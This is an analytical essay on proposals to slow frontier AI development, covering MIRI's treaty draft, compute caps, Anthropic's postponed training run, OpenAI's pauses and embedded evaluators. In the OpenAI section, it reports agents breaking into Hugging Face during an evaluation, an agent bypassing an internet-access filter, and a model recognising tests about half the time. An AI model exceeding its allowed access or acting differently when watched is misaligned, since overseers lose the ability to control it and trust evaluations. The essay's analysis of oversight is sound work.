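The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless its development stops, has drafted a much stricter arrangement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, possibly for decades.

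The draft treaty would prohibit training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. So that the calculations can be counted, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

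These limits would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of calculations. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, such as work on better training algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second ban is unusual and sensible. A method for training large models on scattered home computers, for example, might not make any model more capable, but inspectors would no longer know where to look.

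Such a ban mostly ignores the researcher's purpose. A team that found a far more efficient training algorithm while trying to make models honest would still have done restricted work. The difficult cases are those where it is unclear whether the ban covers the research. Most alignment methods are training methods, so someone would have to decide which of them advance AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions narrowly targeted but expect that the list of restricted research may have to grow.

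The draft and the proposed compute cap rest on opposite beliefs about small projects. Westover and Sheffield's cap can ignore work that uses few chips if an idea is worth little until someone has tested it with a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses algorithms because a good idea might need few chips at all. The second view makes checking much harder, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but have to ask a dozen researchers what they are thinking about. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Biological weapons inspectors have found both useful, but neither sufficient.

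Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, cost industry and investors money, create some openings for authoritarian rule and risk exposing secrets during inspections, but they think extinction would be worse. They also admit that no government has the political will to adopt it now.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

A delay would harm people even if a catastrophe is also possible. IFP stresses that slower progress could postpone economic growth, scientific discoveries and cures for disease. The cap would partly make up for this by giving customers far more access to today's models, but that access would not help patients who need a drug that only a better model could help to find.

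Limiting American companies' compute could also let Chinese rivals catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and concludes that limits on compute would shrink this lead but probably not eliminate it. The article gives two reasons why even a year's delay might not erase the lead. First, Chinese companies save a lot of effort by following closely, for instance by training on the output of American models, and would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Without this help, the article estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. Second, each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute loses less ground than one might expect. The conclusion is reasonable, but the argument about copying applies less to a Chinese company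 that has nearly caught up.

Companies will object that these disclosures would reveal their secrets. A rival who saw a company's spending of compute on capabilities every fortnight could guess when its next model was due, and 30 project descriptions might reveal a research direction. An auditor can see more than the public does, and an assessor embedded in the company could see more still. Some business customers also pay for terms under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log would not include those transcripts, so the auditor would know that the chips had served a customer but not what the customer had asked for. This matters because, as Lifland notes, a company could get research done through models that are officially serving the public.

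A cap would also give companies a stronger reason for safetywashing. At present, a company that labels capabilities research as safety gets some good publicity. Under a cap, it would also get more compute for the research it most wants to do. Counting projects as capabilities research when their classification is in doubt would limit this gain, but it would hurt honest safety teams, whose projects would compete with money-making work for the capped 15%. A company may then drop a safety project that has large benefits and a small side effect on capabilities.

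An auditor could reduce both problems by testing capabilities before and after a few of the sampled projects. If the tests showed no capability gain, a team whose project had been counted against the cap could use that result to get it reclassified.

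## Anthropic's postponed training run and evaluators inside companies

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next leading AI model so that it could first improve safety and security. A company can sincerely delay training for this reason and still lose very little capability. Outsiders depend on Anthropic for most of the facts, although a small team of independent assessors now works in its offices.

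### What stopped and what continued

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei's reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to align it better with human values. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

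Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Other capability work continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports a footnote in which Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Anthropic also kept selling new products. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, it released two models on 9 November but held back some newer ones from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

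Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic itself decides what counts as satisfactory.

### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the training start.

On 26 October Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first public share sale. The risk section disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that the delay really happened. The filing also came before the November essay, which shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay. But the stated reason was protection against theft,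 so the filing is much weaker support for Amodei's claim about alignment.

| Subject | Evidence outsiders have | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training schedule | The October filing and the essay | A plan dated before the decision, and the day the run starts |
| Staff transfers | Amodei's figures | Team lists from before, now and six months later |
| Smaller research | Amodei's footnote | The number and size of experiments since November |
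| Freed compute | A general statement that resources are moving | A log of what ran on the chips reserved for the postponed run |

The last row matters because idle chips are expensive, so Anthropic is probably using them for something else. If it is using them to serve customers or test safeguards, the delay has moved compute away from capabilities research. If it is running hundreds of small experiments on better training methods, much of the compute is still going to capabilities research. The compute disclosures that the AI Futures Project proposes would help tell these cases apart.

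An assessor with enough access could check the dates without publishing secrets. METR did something similar for its November report on Anthropic, identifying three unreleased models and the months their training finished, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If METR could publish those dates, it could presumably also confirm that a run planned for November had not started by January.

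### How much six weeks slows progress

Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the postponed run sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

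The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research and development continues, so better training methods may be ready when the run starts. The calculation covers only the postponed run, so moving more than 100 engineers to safety and security could slow progress further.

METR's findings make it plausible that postponing one training run has a small effect, because most of Anthropic's AI-assisted research stays in place. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very uncertain about that share.

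At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve, so it could slow down a good deal and still move faster than in 2025.

But the estimate of two or three days is for how much the delay slows dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't measure how much safer the delay makes the next model. If engineers use the six weeks to protect the weights from theft, the delay may be well worthwhile even if it barely slows research. The AI Futures Project also wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, so it holds a six-week delay to a high standard.

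### The dispute over motives

Amodei justifies acting alone with what he calls a "Race to the Top". If one company gains recruits or customers by adopting a responsible practice, competitors have a reason to copy it. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

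Sceptics see a commercial motive. Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei published the essay eleven days later. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise the announcement caused.

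The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Tech Trenches lists a model launch on 22 September, the filing on 26 October, another launch on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. About 77% of the days from September through November were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked well timed too.

A leaked draft bill is better evidence for the sceptics. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting the bill to Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI. In the November essay, Amodei asked for much wider powers to block dangerous models and wanted states to remain free to go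 further in most areas. A company's private requests are a better guide to what it wants from a law than its public essays. But an Anthropic policy official had said soon after the leak that the company would revise the part about state rules, so its position may have changed.

Anthropic has also been reluctant to slow down alone. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures. One executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to apply to the whole industry. Postponing a run for six weeks goes slightly beyond that. Anthropic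 also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and weaken its position against competitors.

Commercial and protective motives also overlap here, because model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property. A company that cared only about profit might delay a run to prevent theft of its weights, and preventing the theft would still make the public safer. A better test of Anthropic's motives would come if its security work were unfinished in January and a competitor had just released a stronger model. Extending the delay would then be expensive, so a company that wanted only good publicity probably wouldn't do it.

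### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026, both times after its AI agents misbehaved. In July, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. By its own account in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says the purpose was to tighten security and run more safety tests on a model called Astra. The testers found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The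 pause gave the testers more time, but OpenAI had not made the release depend on a clear answer.

On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued training that used no tools. If it applies only to inference (running a finished model), all training of those models had to stop. The press mostly interpreted the announcement as a halt to training. OpenAI later dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

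| Pause | Stated scope | Outside the scope | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | Other training | Two weeks for the first; OpenAI restarted the second on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Work on the most capable models, at least where they use tools | Less capable models and possibly training without tools | OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
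| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of one model | Smaller research and product releases | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress by January |

OpenAI's September pause has the broadest wording. It followed a specific failure, so outsiders can ask whether an agent could still get past the filter. Anthropic's delay is more impressive as a precaution because no incident forced it, but a general wish for better security and alignment is harder to check. Each company decides when its own condition is met. Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI's rules since 2025 allow it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, so another company's decision could weaken a future pause.

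On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligent AI may become. They proposed no threshold or date and did not say who would enforce the limits.

### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next one

Holding back a product does not stop its developer from using it internally. Elon Musk made a similar point in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A waiting period restricts internal use instead. For a fixed time after developing a stronger model, a company may not use it to make future models more capable.

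Amodei wants American law to set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it. He accepts that AI companies already use models for routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data. The wait is meant to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

The rule slows research because the company has to work with older assistants. Suppose that help from AI would otherwise double the pace of research every six months. A company restricted to models three months old would work at about 71% of the pace it could have reached, and with a two-week wait it would work at about 95%. (This leaves out the further effect of slower research on how good the next assistants are.)

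Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for two milestones:

| Wait | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could perhaps avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

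Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Keeping the rule would delay fully automated AI research by several times as long as the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities, though the postponed run got more press coverage. Lifland also thinks the trial is useful practice for longer waits.

The company may still use a new model for alignment, security and safety work during the two weeks. This exception makes sense because safety researchers need to study the new model and may get better results with its help. But someone has to decide which projects qualify, since an alignment method may also improve general ability. Tech Trenches notes that the essay does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a log of jobs that used the new model.

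A law would also have to define when the wait begins. Developers can use early versions of a model during training, so a wait that started only at the end of training would miss some of the most useful weeks.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent assessors with roughly an employee's access. He called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI later signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

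On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started work. They have company laptops, desks and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The evaluators do not have access to customer data, confidential legal advice or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it may share them if there is a strong enough reason.

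METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it has defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and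 is talking to Hugging Face.

Anthropic requires, among other things, that evaluators own no stake in the company and not depend on it financially. Press accounts don't identify who pays for METR's six people. The funding matters because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may be careful about what it publishes. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank examination, but bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss.

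Six people also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators, and another security specialist quoted there called it the best news of his week. A small team can do useful work if it picks its questions well. To check a delayed training run, it needs only a few dated documents and the records of one group of chips.

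METR's November report gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve with deep access, although Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that project as separate from the embedded team. METR found an acceleration that was hard to see in the public models alone. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the results showed Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, as McCandlish accepted in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

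### Judging safeguards or judging purpose

Embedded evaluators could in principle judge whether a project is really safety work, but this is not their main task. In September, Amodei asked them to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its training methods produce aligned models. The law he proposed in November would have them assess whether safety practices and risk controls are adequate and work as described. A company could pass both reviews while putting nearly all its compute into capabilities research, as long as it did that research carefully.

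The waiting period would also require a judgement about purpose, because safety work is exempt from it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could decide which projects qualify. METR's team would be better placed to do this than anyone outside the company, since they can ask researchers what a project is for and look at its results. They would find changes to a model's architecture hardest to judge. Anthropic plans to assess whether important new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. If a new algorithm changes the architecture, METR might have to accept Anthropic's description unless the company agreed to show it the details.
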